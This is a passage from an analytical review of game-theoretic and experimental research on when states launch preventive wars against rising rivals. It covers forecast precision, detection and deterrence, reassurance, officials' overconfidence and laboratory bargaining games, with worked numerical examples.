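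A lack of news can also make a state more suspicious. In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, Bas and Coe modeled a rival that must complete two stages to build a nuclear weapon. Progress depends partly on luck, and the other state only occasionally learns which stage the rival has reached. Suppose the rival has a 30 per cent chance of completing the first stage in each period and, once that is done, a 10 per cent chance per period of completing the second. By their formula, the chance that it has reached the second stage is 28 per cent after one period without news, 77 per cent after five and 94 per cent after ten.

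If the watching state would attack a rival known to be in the second stage, it tolerates the programme at first, then attacks when it learns that the rival has reached that stage or after enough periods without news. According to the article's abstract, the state waits until proliferation seems imminent, and some of the resulting wars may be mistaken. This behaviour is close to the hazard rate rule, because the rival is much more likely to finish soon from the second stage than from the first. It also supports the idea of a late strike without requiring a precise date, since the state only needs to recognize that the danger has become high.

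If the second stage is the easier one, with a 50 per cent chance of completion in each period instead of 10, a long silence is mixed evidence. The rival has had more time to reach that stage, but a rival that had reached it would probably have a weapon by now. The state's suspicion that the rival is in the second stage therefore levels off at about 43 per cent, which may not be enough to justify an attack however long the silence lasts.

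### Slow declines

A power shift may have no closing date. Krainin (2017), in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, showed that slow shifts can cause war if they persist, and that the war may come only after a delay. Powell's result for a single jump, taken alone, might suggest that a decline of a few points a year is too slow to cause a war.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Two states divide a prize worth 1 a year indefinitely, and each year counts for 2 per cent less than the one before, so the whole stream is worth 50. War destroys a fifth of that value. The declining state has a 90 per cent chance of winning a war today, and this chance will fall by 5 points a year for ten years, to 40 per cent. Each year's fall is far smaller than the 25 points that Powell's rule requires.

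Fighting today is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 50, or 36, to the declining state. In ten years, the rival will be able to get 0.6 × 0.8 × 50, or 24, by fighting, so it will accept nothing less. That is worth about 19.6 today. Even if the rival gave up the entire prize for the next ten years, the declining state could keep at most the remaining 30.4. It therefore fights, although the decline is gradual and both sides fully foresee it.

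If the decline will start in twenty years instead, fighting today is still worth 36, but the declining state can do better by waiting. It can take 92 per cent of the prize each year, which leaves the rival as well off as war would, and fight when the twenty years are up. This is worth about 39.3, because it delays the destruction. War then comes after a long peace in which the balance of power hasn't changed, and someone who looked only at recent shifts would see no reason for it.

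The state again strikes at the last good moment, but being late matters less than it did when the window shut all at once. Each year of decline lowers the value of fighting by 2. The state would still choose war after three years, when its chance of winning is 75 per cent, but after four it would do better to accept a bargain. Uncertainty about when the decline will begin therefore gives a state less reason to strike early if the decline is slow.

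### Good moments before the last one

In the calculations with a fixed closing date, the state's loss from striking is the same whenever it strikes. In practice the loss may vary with the weather, the rival's alertness or trouble at home. Suppose a strike in any given month would bring a loss of either 20 or 60, with even odds, and the state knows that it has 24 monthly chances. If delay has no other benefit, it should strike in the first low-loss month, which on average will be the second. If delay is also worth 2 a month, it should wait until four chances remain and then strike in the first low-loss month. If none comes, it strikes at the last chance anyway. So even a state that knows the exact date may strike somewhat before the end, or well before it if delay is worth little.

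The model in Bester and Konrad's *Easy targets and the timing of conflict* (2003) has no long-term decline. Two rulers each receive a random income every period, which limits what they can spend on a war, and the winner keeps both territories permanently. The rulers may wait a long time until one of them is weak enough to be an easy target, and then the stronger one attacks. Bester and Konrad point out that this is the opposite of the usual prediction that war becomes likelier as the weaker side catches up. Their model also has an equilibrium in which war breaks out immediately, simply because each ruler expects the other to attack. Where strength fluctuates a lot, a war that looks like an attempt to strike before a rival catches up may actually be an attack on a rival that is temporarily weak.

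Sabotage by computer involves a similar choice. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) considers when a state should use a hidden flaw in a target's software, since using it now may mean losing it for later. The state should wait until the stakes are high enough, but the flaw may be discovered and repaired in the meantime. ITPro's *Researchers create cyber attack strike time formula* quotes Iliev's advice to use such a resource sooner if it is less likely to last. The hazard rate here applies to the state's own weapon. Even a state that knows exactly when its rival will become dangerous may have to strike years earlier, because its means of attack might not last until then.

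### Preparation, moving forecasts and temporary effects

A strike also takes time to prepare. If the window closes at month 24 and preparation takes six months, leaders must decide by month 18 whether to start preparing. They can still call the strike off after that, so they have less reason to be cautious about ordering preparations than about striking.

Fast preparation can make up for a vague date. Suppose the window could close at any time in the next 48 months, but the state will always have three months' warning. If it can prepare a strike within two months, it can wait for the warning and still act in time. If it needs six months, the warning comes too late, and it has to act on the vague forecast. So if two states have the same intelligence, the one that can prepare faster could wait longer.

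The forecast date can also change while the state prepares. Suppose that preparation takes four months and that new information shifts the expected closing date by a standard deviation of 2 months every month. Over four months, the shifts have a combined standard deviation of 4 months. To keep the risk of being late at about 5 per cent, the state has to give the order when the expected date is about 10.6 months away, which allows 4 months for preparation and a margin of 6.6. The margin depends on how stable the forecast is, so an agency that names an exact month but changes it at every meeting gives leaders little help in choosing the last moment to give the order.

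If the expected date keeps moving back, so that the window for a strike is always two years from closing, a state that waits for the last moment may never strike. That is a good outcome if the rival really is running late, but a bad one if analysts have merely postponed the date each time the predicted danger failed to appear.

Many strikes would only postpone the rival's rise, and how this affects the timing depends on what the strike destroys. If a rival needs 24 months to build a weapon and a raid would send it back to the beginning, a raid at month 6 postpones completion from month 24 to month 30, while one at month 23 postpones it to month 47. Each month of waiting adds a month to the setback, which is a further reason to strike late. If the raid would set the rival back twelve months whenever it came, waiting would not lengthen the setback.

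Any strike is also less attractive if its effect is temporary, as Levy argued. At an interest rate of 5 per cent a year, postponing a loss of 100 by five years is worth about 22, well below the strike's cost of 40. The strike would have to delay the loss by about ten and a half years to be worth its cost.

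## When the rival can hide its build-up or be deterred from it

The analysis so far assumes that a state can forecast its rival's rise but not influence it. But a rival usually chooses whether to build an army or a bomb, and it may decide not to if it expects the other state to notice and attack. Better information could then prevent both the build-up and the strike.

### Detection as a deterrent

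Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, model this decision in two periods. The rival first chooses, in secret, whether to pay a cost k to arm. If it arms, the other state detects this with probability ps, and the model has no false alarms. The other state then either strikes, which stops any build-up, or offers the rival a share of what they are disputing. If the rival has armed and the other state doesn't strike, the build-up is complete by the second period and the rival can demand more.

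Suppose the prize is worth 1 in each period. Fighting for it is worth 0.2 to the rival now and would be worth 0.6 after the rival arms. That gain of 0.4 comes a period later, so both sides discount it to 0.36. Arming costs 0.09, and a preventive war costs the other state 0.2.

Peace would hold if arming cost more than 0.36, because the rival wouldn't arm, or if a preventive war cost more than 0.36, because the other state would tolerate the build-up. Here both costs are lower, so the rival is tempted to arm and the other state is tempted to stop it. The outcome therefore depends on detection.

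Say the other state strikes only when it detects arming. The rival then gets away with arming with probability 1 − ps, and it won't try if

(1 − ps) × 0.36 ≤ 0.09.

So peace holds once ps reaches 0.75. The rival doesn't arm, and the other state never has to carry out its threat.

If ps is only 0.5, arming would bring the rival 0.18 on average for a cost of 0.09, so it would always arm. Knowing this, the other state would strike even when it had detected nothing. But a rival that was sure of an attack wouldn't spend money on arming, and the other state would then have no reason to attack. So neither side can settle on a policy that the other could predict.

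The online appendix that Debs and Monteiro (2016) wrote for the article gives the probabilities at which neither side has a reason to change its behaviour. The rival arms with probability

1 / [ps + (1 − ps) × 0.36/0.2],

which is 0.71. When the other state detects nothing, it holds back with probability 0.09 / [(1 − ps) × 0.36], which is 0.5.

In 100 such confrontations, the rival would arm in about 71. The other state would detect 36 of these build-ups and strike. It would detect nothing in the remaining 64 and strike in half of them. That makes 68 wars, and in 14 of them, about a fifth, the rival wasn't arming.

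| Chance of detection | Rival arms | Strike when nothing is detected | Chance of war | Share of wars that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 56% | 75% | 75% | 44% |
| 25% | 63% | 67% | 72% | 35% |
| 50% | 71% | 50% | 68% | 21% |
| 70% | 81% | 17% | 64% | 5% |
| 75% or more | 0% | 0% | 0% | – |

Better detection steadily reduces the number of mistaken wars, but the total number of wars hardly changes until detection reaches 75 per cent, when war disappears. Below that threshold, the rival arms more often as detection improves, because the other state is more willing to trust a search that finds nothing and the rival takes advantage of this. Inspections of weapons sites or disclosure of progress in AI might therefore do little to prevent war if they improved detection but left it below the threshold.

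The sudden change at 75 per cent is probably an artefact of the model, in which both sides know ps exactly. Real governments would disagree about ps, so the number of wars would presumably fall more gradually. The probabilities the model gives for each side's choices make more sense as the other side's uncertainty about what it will do than as governments deciding on war at random.

### Strikes on rivals that are not arming

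Debs and Monteiro find that a state whose strikes work better makes more mistakes. In a longer version of their model, a preventive war keeps the rival from arming for N periods. If N is larger, each war protects the state for longer, so it is willing to strike on weaker suspicion, and the rival responds by arming less often. But the state still strikes just as often when it has detected nothing, because that frequency depends on how tempting it is for the rival to arm. More of those strikes therefore hit a rival that isn't arming.

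The two-period version ends before the effect of a strike could wear off, but halving the cost of a preventive war to 0.1 has a similar effect. With ps at 0.5, the share of the time that the rival arms falls from 71 to 43 per cent. The probability of war falls slightly, to 61 per cent, but 46 per cent of wars are now mistaken.

Debs and Monteiro illustrate the argument with the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, in which a powerful state attacked a much weaker one on ambiguous evidence that the weaker state was arming. The case fits the model only partly, because the model's attacker knows it may be wrong and strikes anyway, whereas the Bush administration's mistake looks more like overprecision.

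False alarms make deterrence harder to sustain. If the rival never armed, every alarm would be false, and a state that knew this would ignore alarms. The rival could then arm safely. So even a small rate of false alarms rules out the fully peaceful outcome in the table's last row. If the state detects 80 per cent of build-ups but also gets a false alarm in 5 per cent of cases without a build-up, the rival arms about 7 per cent of the time and the state strikes after nearly every alarm. War comes in about 10 per cent of cases, which is still far below 68 per cent, and 44 per cent of those wars follow false alarms.

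### Rises that happen anyway

Deterrence can't work if the rival has no choice about whether it rises. If the effect stays at 0.36 and the loss from a preventive war at 0.2, but the rise depends on luck, with even odds, then a state strikes only when it puts the probability of the rise above 0.2/0.36, or about 56 per cent. A state with no further information therefore holds back, while a state with perfect information goes to war half the time. If the rise were the rival's choice, perfect information would deter the rival and so prevent war completely.

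Debs and Monteiro's data suggest that sudden shifts in power mostly result from deliberate choices. Among major powers between 1816 and 2007, relative power measured by economic size and population shifted by more than 10 per cent in a year in only 0.25 per cent of cases. On military measures, shifts that large occurred in 5.45 per cent of cases, about 22 times as often. Economic growth may give a state the means to arm, but the state can choose not to use them, as Kocher notes of Japan and Germany in the 1980s.

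The figures cover changes within single years, so they leave out slow declines, which Krainin showed can also lead to war. Some of the military jumps were probably mobilizations for wars that had already begun. The data are good evidence that economies rarely overtake each other in a year, but weaker evidence that dangerous shifts are nearly always deliberate.

A rival's rise is often partly a choice. A rival might build reactors mainly for electricity and gain a route to a weapon as well. Suppose the investment in the example has civilian benefits worth 0.05, which the rival keeps even if it suffers a strike. The net cost of arming then falls from 0.09 to 0.04, and the chance of detection must reach 89 per cent, rather than 75, to deter the rival. If the civilian benefits exceeded 0.09, the rival would invest even if the other state were certain to find out and attack.

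Detecting a build-up is also different from forecasting its effect. In an example where ps is again 0.5, the effect of arming will be either 0.18 or 0.54, with equal odds. If neither side knows which, both act on the average of 0.36, and war comes 68 per cent of the time. If both know, the smaller effect isn't worth a war and the larger one leads to war 76 per cent of the time, so the overall chance of war falls to 38 per cent.

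But if the two possible effects are 0.08 and 0.30, the average is 0.19, which is less than a preventive war costs. Without a better forecast, the rival arms and the other state tolerates it. With one, the rival doesn't arm if the effect is 0.08, but an effect of 0.30 leads to war 64 per cent of the time, so the overall chance of war rises from zero to 32 per cent. A better forecast can thus make war more or less likely, even when the rival can choose not to arm.

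Historical data give the hypothesis some support here. *Essays on Power Shifts, Information Uncertainty and International Conflict*, a Vanderbilt dissertation, measures how uncertain states were about future military power and finds that large expected shifts were less likely to provoke war when they were more uncertain. *Peaceful Uncertainty* also reports that tests on power shifts and interstate wars support its model. Neither finding contradicts Debs and Monteiro, because a state can be quite sure that its rival is arming but very unsure how strong it will become. However, cases with uncertain forecasts may differ from cases with clear ones in other ways, so these comparisons can't show that a given state would have gone to war if its forecast had been more precise.

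Bas and Coe's two-stage model of a nuclear programme gives another reason for caution about detection. According to the abstract of *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, better monitoring may encourage proliferation, and so may measures that slow a programme down. A state that expects news soon has reason to wait for it, and the rival may finish the weapon in the meantime. Also according to the abstract, a programme's progress and intelligence estimates of it explain the outcomes of most confrontations between a would-be nuclear power and a potential attacker. If that is right, forecasts matter a good deal in practice, even though improving them doesn't always reduce both wars and weapons.

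### Reassurance by the rising state

A rising state that fears attack can limit its own rise. Fuerst (2010), in *On the Strategic Implications of Power Shifts*, argues that the danger of preventive war is generally overrated because rising states have strong reasons to restrain themselves. They need only keep the shift in power small enough that the declining state would rather accept it than fight.

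Fuerst examines several ways a rising state might try to reassure the other state. Spending money only to show good faith has no strategic value in the model, since it leaves the rising state just as strong later. A political promise can work if the rising state's leaders would suffer for breaking it, and so can a limit on its future forces. Both reduce the commitment problem itself, whereas Yoder's signals are meant to reveal what the rising state wants.

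The two-period example from the start shows what a limit on forces could achieve. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, and the declining state fights if its chance of winning will fall from 90 per cent to below 60. If the rival's full rise would reduce that chance to 30 per cent, the declining state will attack, and the rival can expect only 0.1. If the rival stops halfway, leaving the declining state with a 60 per cent chance, it can have peace and get 0.3 in the second period, three times as much as it can expect from a full rise.

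*Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011) proves a general version of this. If two fully informed states can negotiate over their military strength as well as over the prize, war never occurs in the model, however large or rapid the coming shift in power. States do negotiate over military strength. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit intermediate-range missiles in 1987, and India and Pakistan withdrew troops from their border in 2002.

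Such bargains can fail if one state cares more about the future than the other, or if a third state is involved. They can also fail because of domestic politics, or because territory and other sources of power are often valuable in themselves. Chadefaux assumes complete information, but in practice an arms limit does little good if the rival can secretly break it, so the declining state would still need good detection.

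Fuerst tests his argument on three cases. Between 1949 and 1955, West Germany reassured France by joining it in a coal and steel community and negotiating over a common European army. France eventually accepted limited German rearmament. In the 1930s, Germany saw that France was unwilling to act, so it pressed its demands instead of offering reassurance. Between 1952 and 1956, Egypt failed to reassure Israel, mainly for domestic reasons, and Fuerst largely attributes Israel's 1956 attack to this failure.

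The Egyptian case best supports the claim that reassurance matters, since it links the lack of reassurance to a war. West Germany is weaker evidence. In 1949 it had no army and foreign troops were stationed on its territory, so it had little choice but to be accommodating. German policy in the 1930s shows that a rival doesn't need to reassure a state that won't fight. Even a precise forecast of its rise would give such a rival little reason for restraint.

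The stronger state must also reassure its rival, which will accept limits or inspections only if it expects to be left in peace afterwards. Debs (2024), in *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance*, gives the example of Libya. Muammar Gaddafi agreed to give up a nuclear weapons programme after the invasion of Iraq, but NATO-backed rebels overthrew and killed him in 2011. When an American official proposed the "Libya model" for North Korea in 2018, Kim Jong Un had reason to be sceptical.

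Debs doubts that such mistrust is enough to cause a war, because the weaker side can demand more at the start to make up for what it expects to lose later. In Debs's model, the greater danger is that a strong state hopes to crush its opponent and never have to make concessions again. Debs adds that a shift of a given size is more dangerous if the rising state starts out weaker. In the two-period example, a fall of 40 percentage points in the declining state's chance of winning leads to war if that chance starts at 90 per cent, but not if it starts at 70.

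### When the rival knows the forecast too

A forecast can affect the rival's behaviour only if the rival knows of it. Suppose the state can detect 80 per cent of build-ups but keeps this secret, and the rival believes the figure is 50 per cent. The rival arms 71 per cent of the time, as before, and the state detects the build-up and strikes in 57 per cent of all cases. If the state had revealed its true detection rate and the rival had believed it, the rival would not have armed and there would have been no war. Intelligence agencies have good reasons to protect their methods, but secrecy about what they can detect weakens deterrence.

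A rival that learns how closely the other state is watching may try harder to hide its build-up. In the Debs and Monteiro model, better secrecy benefits the rival only if the other state does not know about it. If the other state knows that its chance of detecting a build-up has fallen from 75 to 50 per cent, it strikes more often without evidence. This offsets the rival's gain from escaping detection more often, so the rival's average payoff stays the same and the other state bears the whole loss. If the other state still believes that it can detect 75 per cent of build-ups when it detects only half, the rival can arm every time and succeed in half the cases.

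A rising state can also use negotiations to hide its build-up. *The Politics of Delay in Crisis Negotiation* (Dong 2023) models a state that stalls talks while it gains strength. Because talks often stall for innocent reasons too, the other state can't be sure the delay is deliberate, and it tolerates the delay if it thinks a rise is unlikely. This allows some large power shifts to happen peacefully. In the model, none would if the other state could recognize deliberate delays.

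That protection weakens with each delay. Suppose that one rival in five is rising and always stalls, while talks with the others stall half the time by accident. The chance that the rival is rising is 33 per cent after one delay, 50 per cent after two and 67 per cent after three. If the threshold for a strike were 56 per cent, the third delay would be enough. Dong compares this with the talks between Japan and Russia that began in August 1903. Russian diplomats blamed slow replies on bureaucratic procedure, illness in the royal family and the emperor's holiday plans. Japan tolerated this at first, then concluded that Russia was using the time to strengthen its forces, and went to war in 1904.

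In 1915, by contrast, Japan tolerated Chinese delays over its Twenty-One Demands, which would have given Japan control over vital functions of the Chinese government. The Chinese foreign minister cited ill health and had his staff serve tea and cigarettes during the long meetings, while Chinese diplomats secretly sought foreign support. The settlement left Japan worse off than when it began. The other side was stalling in both cases, but Japan recognized this in time to act only in 1904.

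A precise forecast can become useless if the rival can secretly speed up its build-up. Suppose both sides know that, at the present pace, the window for a preventive strike will close at month 24. The state would like to wait until month 23. But if the rival can secretly save up to six months with a crash programme, the state can be sure of being in time only if it strikes before month 18. The forecast was precise only about what the rival would do if it didn't react. The state could therefore strike earlier because a crash programme is possible, even if the rival never uses one.

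Dispersing facilities raises the cost of a strike, but partial dispersal can make war more likely. In the example with ps at 0.5, if dispersal raises the cost of a preventive war from 0.2 to 0.3, the rival arms 91 per cent of the time and the chance of war rises from 68 to 73 per cent. The other state gives up on striking only if the cost rises above 0.36, and the build-up then goes ahead in peace.

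The rival could also offer terms, and a shared forecast can help it offer enough. In the earlier example where the state had nothing to learn by waiting, a payment of just over 10 would prevent a strike when the chance of a rise was 50 per cent. If the state puts the chance at 90 per cent, the rival would have to pay just over 50.

Suppose that the rival would lose 60 in a strike and can't tell which of the two forecasts the state holds. If both are equally likely, the rival loses about 35 on average by making a low offer, including the even chance of a strike, and 50 for certain by making a high one. It therefore makes the low offer, and the state strikes whenever its forecast is the more alarming one. If the rival knew the forecast, it would concede 50 or 10 as required, and there would be no strike. But the rival couldn't rely on the state's word, because the state would get more by exaggerating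 its alarm. The state would need to show the rival some of its evidence, which could reveal how it was watching.

Offering concessions for restraint gives the rival a reason to wait for better terms. In a study of deals to stop nuclear programmes, Bas and Coe find that agreements are most likely when a programme is rudimentary or when the other state believes it is nearly complete, and that a deal is possible only if damaging conflict would otherwise follow. A late deal has to be more generous than an early one, and the threat behind it is immediate conflict rather than sanctions. A rival that expects the better terms will therefore refuse an early deal and continue its programme. If both sides can see how close the programme is to completion, they may reach that late stage without a deal, and the state will then either make large concessions or strike.

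## How officials respond to precise and vague estimates

In the models so far, leaders take a forecast at face value and act on it correctly. Real officials may read more into an exact-looking estimate than the evidence supports. American intelligence agencies gave this as a reason for vague wording in a 2007 report on Iraq, explaining that numbers "would imply more rigor than we intend".

### Probabilities in words and in numbers

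*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this fear on 407 national security officials and 3,017 online respondents. The officials were students on advanced military courses, most of them American officers at about the rank of colonel. In one scenario, the Islamic State is holding three American aid workers, and the military has a plan to rescue them from a compound in Syria. Some respondents, chosen at random, read that the hostages were "likely" to be there and that special forces were "very likely" to get them out alive if they were. The others read 65 per cent and 80 per cent instead. Everyone then used seven-point scales to rate their support for the mission and their support for waiting for more information.

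The second group of officials, 199 people, saw only this scenario. Their average support for the mission was 5.33 when estimates were in words and 4.52 when they were in numbers. Their average support for waiting was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with numbers. The numbers made them more cautious, the opposite of what the critics feared.

The first group, of 208 officials, also judged a drone strike and a plan to help local forces fight insurgents. Each scenario came in an optimistic, a neutral or a pessimistic version. Across all of them, numerical estimates lowered support by only 0.10 points, which could easily be chance. The first group's result was closer to the second group's on the neutral rescue scenario, the one the second group saw, where numbers lowered support by 0.92 points. None of the other eight combinations of scenario and version showed a significant effect. Among the online respondents,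 a much larger sample, numbers lowered support by 0.45 points on average, and most in the neutral versions. The effect is probably real, but it seems to matter mainly when the decision is close.

Simple arithmetic may partly explain why numbers reduced support for the mission. A reader can multiply 65 per cent by 80 per cent and see that the mission has about a 52 per cent chance of saving the hostages, whose captors will almost certainly kill them if it fails. Someone who reads "likely" and "very likely" may imagine better odds. Friedman and colleagues leave open whether the officials were weighing the risks more carefully or just disliked basing a decision on numbers. The online results fit the first explanation somewhat better, because numbers reduced support least in the optimistic versions, where the odds were good.

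This is fairly good evidence against the idea that exact probabilities make officials rash, but only indirect evidence about preventive strikes. No scenario involved a rising rival, and the rescue scenario mentioned no deadline, so respondents could ask for more information without any stated risk of being too late. The numbers also did not narrow the forecast, since "65 per cent" leaves the outcome as much in doubt as "likely" does. A direct test would be to tell some officials that a rival will overtake their country in four to six years and others that it will do so in two to twenty, then compare how many favor a strike and when.

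### Ambiguity aversion

Earlier research gave good reason to expect the opposite result. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described what economists now call ambiguity aversion. Suppose one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Most people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever color they have to bet on, although nothing suggests that the second has worse odds. If leaders share this preference, they should act more readily on a precise estimate than on a vague one, as the hypothesis claims.

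But the effect depends on what the estimate is vague about. In the earlier example, a strike brings a loss of 40 and an unstopped rise a loss of 100, so a state that knows the chance of a rise is 30 per cent expects to lose 30 by holding back, and does not strike. If its analysts can say only that the chance is between 10 and 50 per cent, a leader who plans for the worst end of the range expects to lose 50 by holding back, and strikes. The vague forecast of the rival's rise leads to war here because only the loss from striking is known.

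Doubt about whether a strike will succeed has the opposite effect and can lead the state to hold back. Suppose the chance of a rise is 50 per cent, and a failed strike leaves the state with both the losses from striking and the full loss from any rise. If strikes are known to fail 15 per cent of the time, the average loss is 47.5 from striking and 50 from never striking, so the state strikes. If the failure rate could be anything from zero to 30 per cent, the same leader expects a loss of 55 from striking and holds back.

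War is rarely the option with known consequences, so ambiguity aversion probably restrains more leaders than it provokes. In *How Uncertainty about War Outcomes Affects War Onset*, Bas and Schub (2014) found in historical data that greater uncertainty about a war's outcome made war less likely. This supports the link between doubt and caution, but they measured uncertainty about who would win, not about how strong a rival would become.

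### Overconfidence in officials' own estimates

In a second experiment, Friedman and colleagues asked respondents to judge probabilities themselves, on questions such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Some answered in percentages and others chose from seven phrases. The researchers graded the answers with Brier scores. A Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, counted as 1 for true and 0 for false, so lower scores are better.

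Officials who used numbers scored 14 per cent worse than those who used words. They chose extreme probabilities more often, and their answers averaged 26 points from 50 per cent, compared with 19 points for the others. The weakest respondents accounted for most of the difference in scores, and there was no significant difference among the better half. Part of the difference may also come from how the researchers turned phrases into numbers, since other conversions reduced it to 6 or 8 per cent.

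Putting numbers in estimates therefore seems to make the people who read them more cautious and some of the people who write them bolder. Both effects apply when an analyst gives a president a figure of "90 per cent" instead of writing "likely", and the experiments don't show which is larger.

In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) collected 63,130 probability judgments by 1,894 officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. When officials gave a statement a 90 per cent chance of being true, it was true 57 per cent of the time. When they gave it a 10 per cent chance, it was true 32 per cent of the time. Even when they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering "50 per cent" to every question. Officials who answered in words were also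 overconfident, and 32 per cent of the statements they called "almost certain" were false.

Errors of this size would lead overconfident officials to strike at once in many cases where they should wait. Suppose officials put the chance that the rival will rise at 90 per cent when the evidence supports only 57 per cent. At either figure, with the same costs as before, striking is better than never striking. But a state that believes the 90 per cent figure will accept only about a 7 per cent risk of losing its chance to strike while it waits to learn whether the rival will rise. It should accept a risk of about 50 per cent.

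The same bias can also lead officials not to strike when striking would be better. If a strike is worthwhile only when the chance is above 25 per cent, officials who believe a 32 per cent chance is only 10 per cent will hold off. These figures only illustrate the problem, because they come from a mixture of survey questions, not from forecasts of rivals' power.

Officials were also more inclined to believe false statements than to reject true ones. Friedman tested this by reversing some of the questions. For example, half the participants estimated the chance that the Islamic State had killed more civilians than Boko Haram since 2010, and the other half estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more. The two average answers should add up to 100 per cent, but across 280 questions such pairs added up to 110 per cent on average. Analysts asked whether a rival will overtake their country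 may therefore see more danger than analysts asked whether it will stay behind. The bias is only about 5 percentage points per answer, but that could change a close decision.

Friedman connects this bias with the American assessment of Iraq in 2002. Analysts concluded that Iraq was importing aluminum tubes to enrich uranium, but the tubes were for conventional rockets. They might have reduced the error by comparing the two explanations instead of asking only how likely the nuclear one was.

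Some of the overconfidence is easy to correct. Friedman gave a random subset of officials an explanation of how overconfident earlier participants had been, which took them two minutes to read on average. Their Brier scores averaged 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others, and 91 per cent of the improvement came from stating less certainty. They still did worse than they would have by answering "50 per cent" throughout. Each official took only one survey, so the effect may have worn off within days.

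Quick survey answers probably exaggerate the errors in a finished intelligence report. Friedman cites David Mandel and Alan Barnes's study of 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian intelligence unit, which found them underconfident. Nicholas Miller examined 199 American intelligence judgments about nuclear proliferation, a subject much closer to preventive strikes, and found that they were quite overconfident at first but improved over time. Still, first impressions influence later judgments, and leaders don't always wait for a careful report. The surveys included some forecasts, and officials were even more overconfident about those than about present facts, though the forecasting questions may have been harder.

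### Certainty in the records of past crises

In standard bargaining models, certainty about an opponent makes war less likely because each side can find an offer the other will accept. In *Are You Certain?*, Schub argues that this holds only when the evidence justifies the certainty.

Suppose two states dispute something worth 100. A weak opponent would settle for 30 and a strong one would insist on 60. If the first state offers 60, it avoids war and keeps 40. If it offers 30, it keeps 70 when the opponent is weak, but when the opponent is strong it has to fight a war that leaves it with 20. The low offer is worth making only if the chance that the opponent is weak is above 40 per cent.

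Suppose the evidence supports a 30 per cent chance that the opponent is weak enough to accept an offer of 30. A state that judges this chance correctly offers 60, and there is peace. A state that has convinced itself the chance is 90 per cent offers 30, and war follows 70 per cent of the time. If the state really knew the opponent's strength, it would always make the right offer and never fight.

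To test this, Schub collected about 850 texts from declassified memos and meeting transcripts on 44 occasions between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations when the United States could have used force. Schub measured certainty with a dictionary method, which scores a text by the words it contains. State Department officials sounded less certain than other advisers. Greater certainty was associated with peace when State Department officials played a large part in the discussions, and with conflict when they played a small part. The results split similarly by presidents' combat experience, with certainty more closely associated with conflict among presidents who had none.

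*Certainty and War* (Schub 2016) examines two of the failures more closely. Before the Bay of Pigs landing in 1961, Kennedy relied on the CIA, which was confident of a popular uprising in Cuba. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Bush relied on the Pentagon, which was confident that the country would be stable after Saddam Hussein fell. In both cases, less influential advisers had expressed more doubt before the fighting began, so the overprecision was visible at the time.

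The statistical result is weaker than it may appear, because Schub measured how confident advisers sounded, but not whether the evidence justified their confidence, and inferred overprecision from who was left out of the discussions. A president who already wants a war may well exclude diplomats who have doubts, so their absence could result from the decision rather than cause it. The study's 44 cases are too few to separate these explanations with much certainty.

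*Informing the Leader* (Schub 2022) analyzed 5,404 statements by presidents and their advisers from 61 crises, including chances to attack the early Soviet and Chinese nuclear programmes. Diplomats expressed more uncertainty, largely because they talked more about the opponent's politics, which is harder to observe than its forces. But they were no less likely than civilian defense officials to recommend force.

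A leader who hears mostly from military advisers could get a precise forecast of a rival's missiles and overlook how little anyone knows about what the rival will do with them or what would follow an attack.

The hypothesis may also have cause and effect backwards. Dominic Johnson and Dominic Tierney proposed this in *The Rubicon Theory of War* (2011), drawing on psychological experiments in which people weigh their options fairly evenly before a decision, then become more optimistic and less open to contrary evidence once they turn to carrying it out. In their theory, leaders make the same switch when they come to believe that war is imminent, even if they haven't chosen it, and so become overconfident when caution would be most useful.

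If this is right, approaching war may have produced some of the certainty in the records of past crises. The theory also offers a different explanation for strikes near the end of a window. As the date gets closer, leaders may begin to see war as unavoidable and become surer of success without learning anything new. However, Johnson and Tierney focused mainly on confidence about winning, and it is a guess that leaders also become more certain about the rival's future strength.

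### Laboratory games with a known shift in power

Laboratory games can show how people act when they are certain that a rival will overtake them. In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) had 230 students in Nanjing play versions of the two-period bargaining problem. In each period, the rising player offers the declining player a share of 10 tokens, and the declining player accepts or attacks. A war costs each player 5 tokens, and the winner takes the 20 tokens from both periods.

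In the basic version, the declining player has an 80 per cent chance of winning at first and 30 per cent later. Attacking at once is worth 11 tokens on average. The rising player can offer at most 10 in the first period and has no reason to offer anything in the second, so a declining player who cares only about average earnings should always attack. The researchers compared this with a version where the initial chance was 70 per cent, which makes an immediate attack worth 9 tokens, and with another where the rising player could make a binding promise about the second period.

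| Declining player's chance of winning, first and second period | Binding promise | Predicted attacks in the first period | Actual attacks in the first period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, then 30% | No | 100% | 56.6% |
| 70%, then 30% | No | 0% | 41.0% |
| 80%, then 30% | Yes | 0% | 44.3% |

The differences go in the direction the theory predicts but are much smaller than it predicts. More than two in five declining players didn't attack when the forecast was perfectly precise and unfavorable. One likely reason is the small average gain from attacking. When the rising player offered all 10 tokens, the declining player could take them for certain or attack for an average of 11, and only 46.8 per cent attacked. Abbink and colleagues report that letting the players send messages or play repeatedly with the same partner also reduced attacks, and that very high war costs almost eliminated them when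 the first offer was generous enough.

The researchers describe the comparison between the first two versions as a test of a larger and a smaller power shift, but only the declining player's present strength differs. Its later chance of winning is 30 per cent in both. The extra attacks may therefore reflect better current odds as much as fear of future decline, so the comparison is weaker evidence about forecasts than it appears.

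*Rationalist Experiments on War* (2015), a separate set of laboratory experiments, compared the commitment problem with private information, meaning facts about one side that the other can't see. In these experiments, the commitment problem sharply increased conflict, but private information made no significant difference when power was shifting. This is weak evidence against the idea that doubt holds states back, although not knowing something about an opponent is different from having a vague forecast of its rise.

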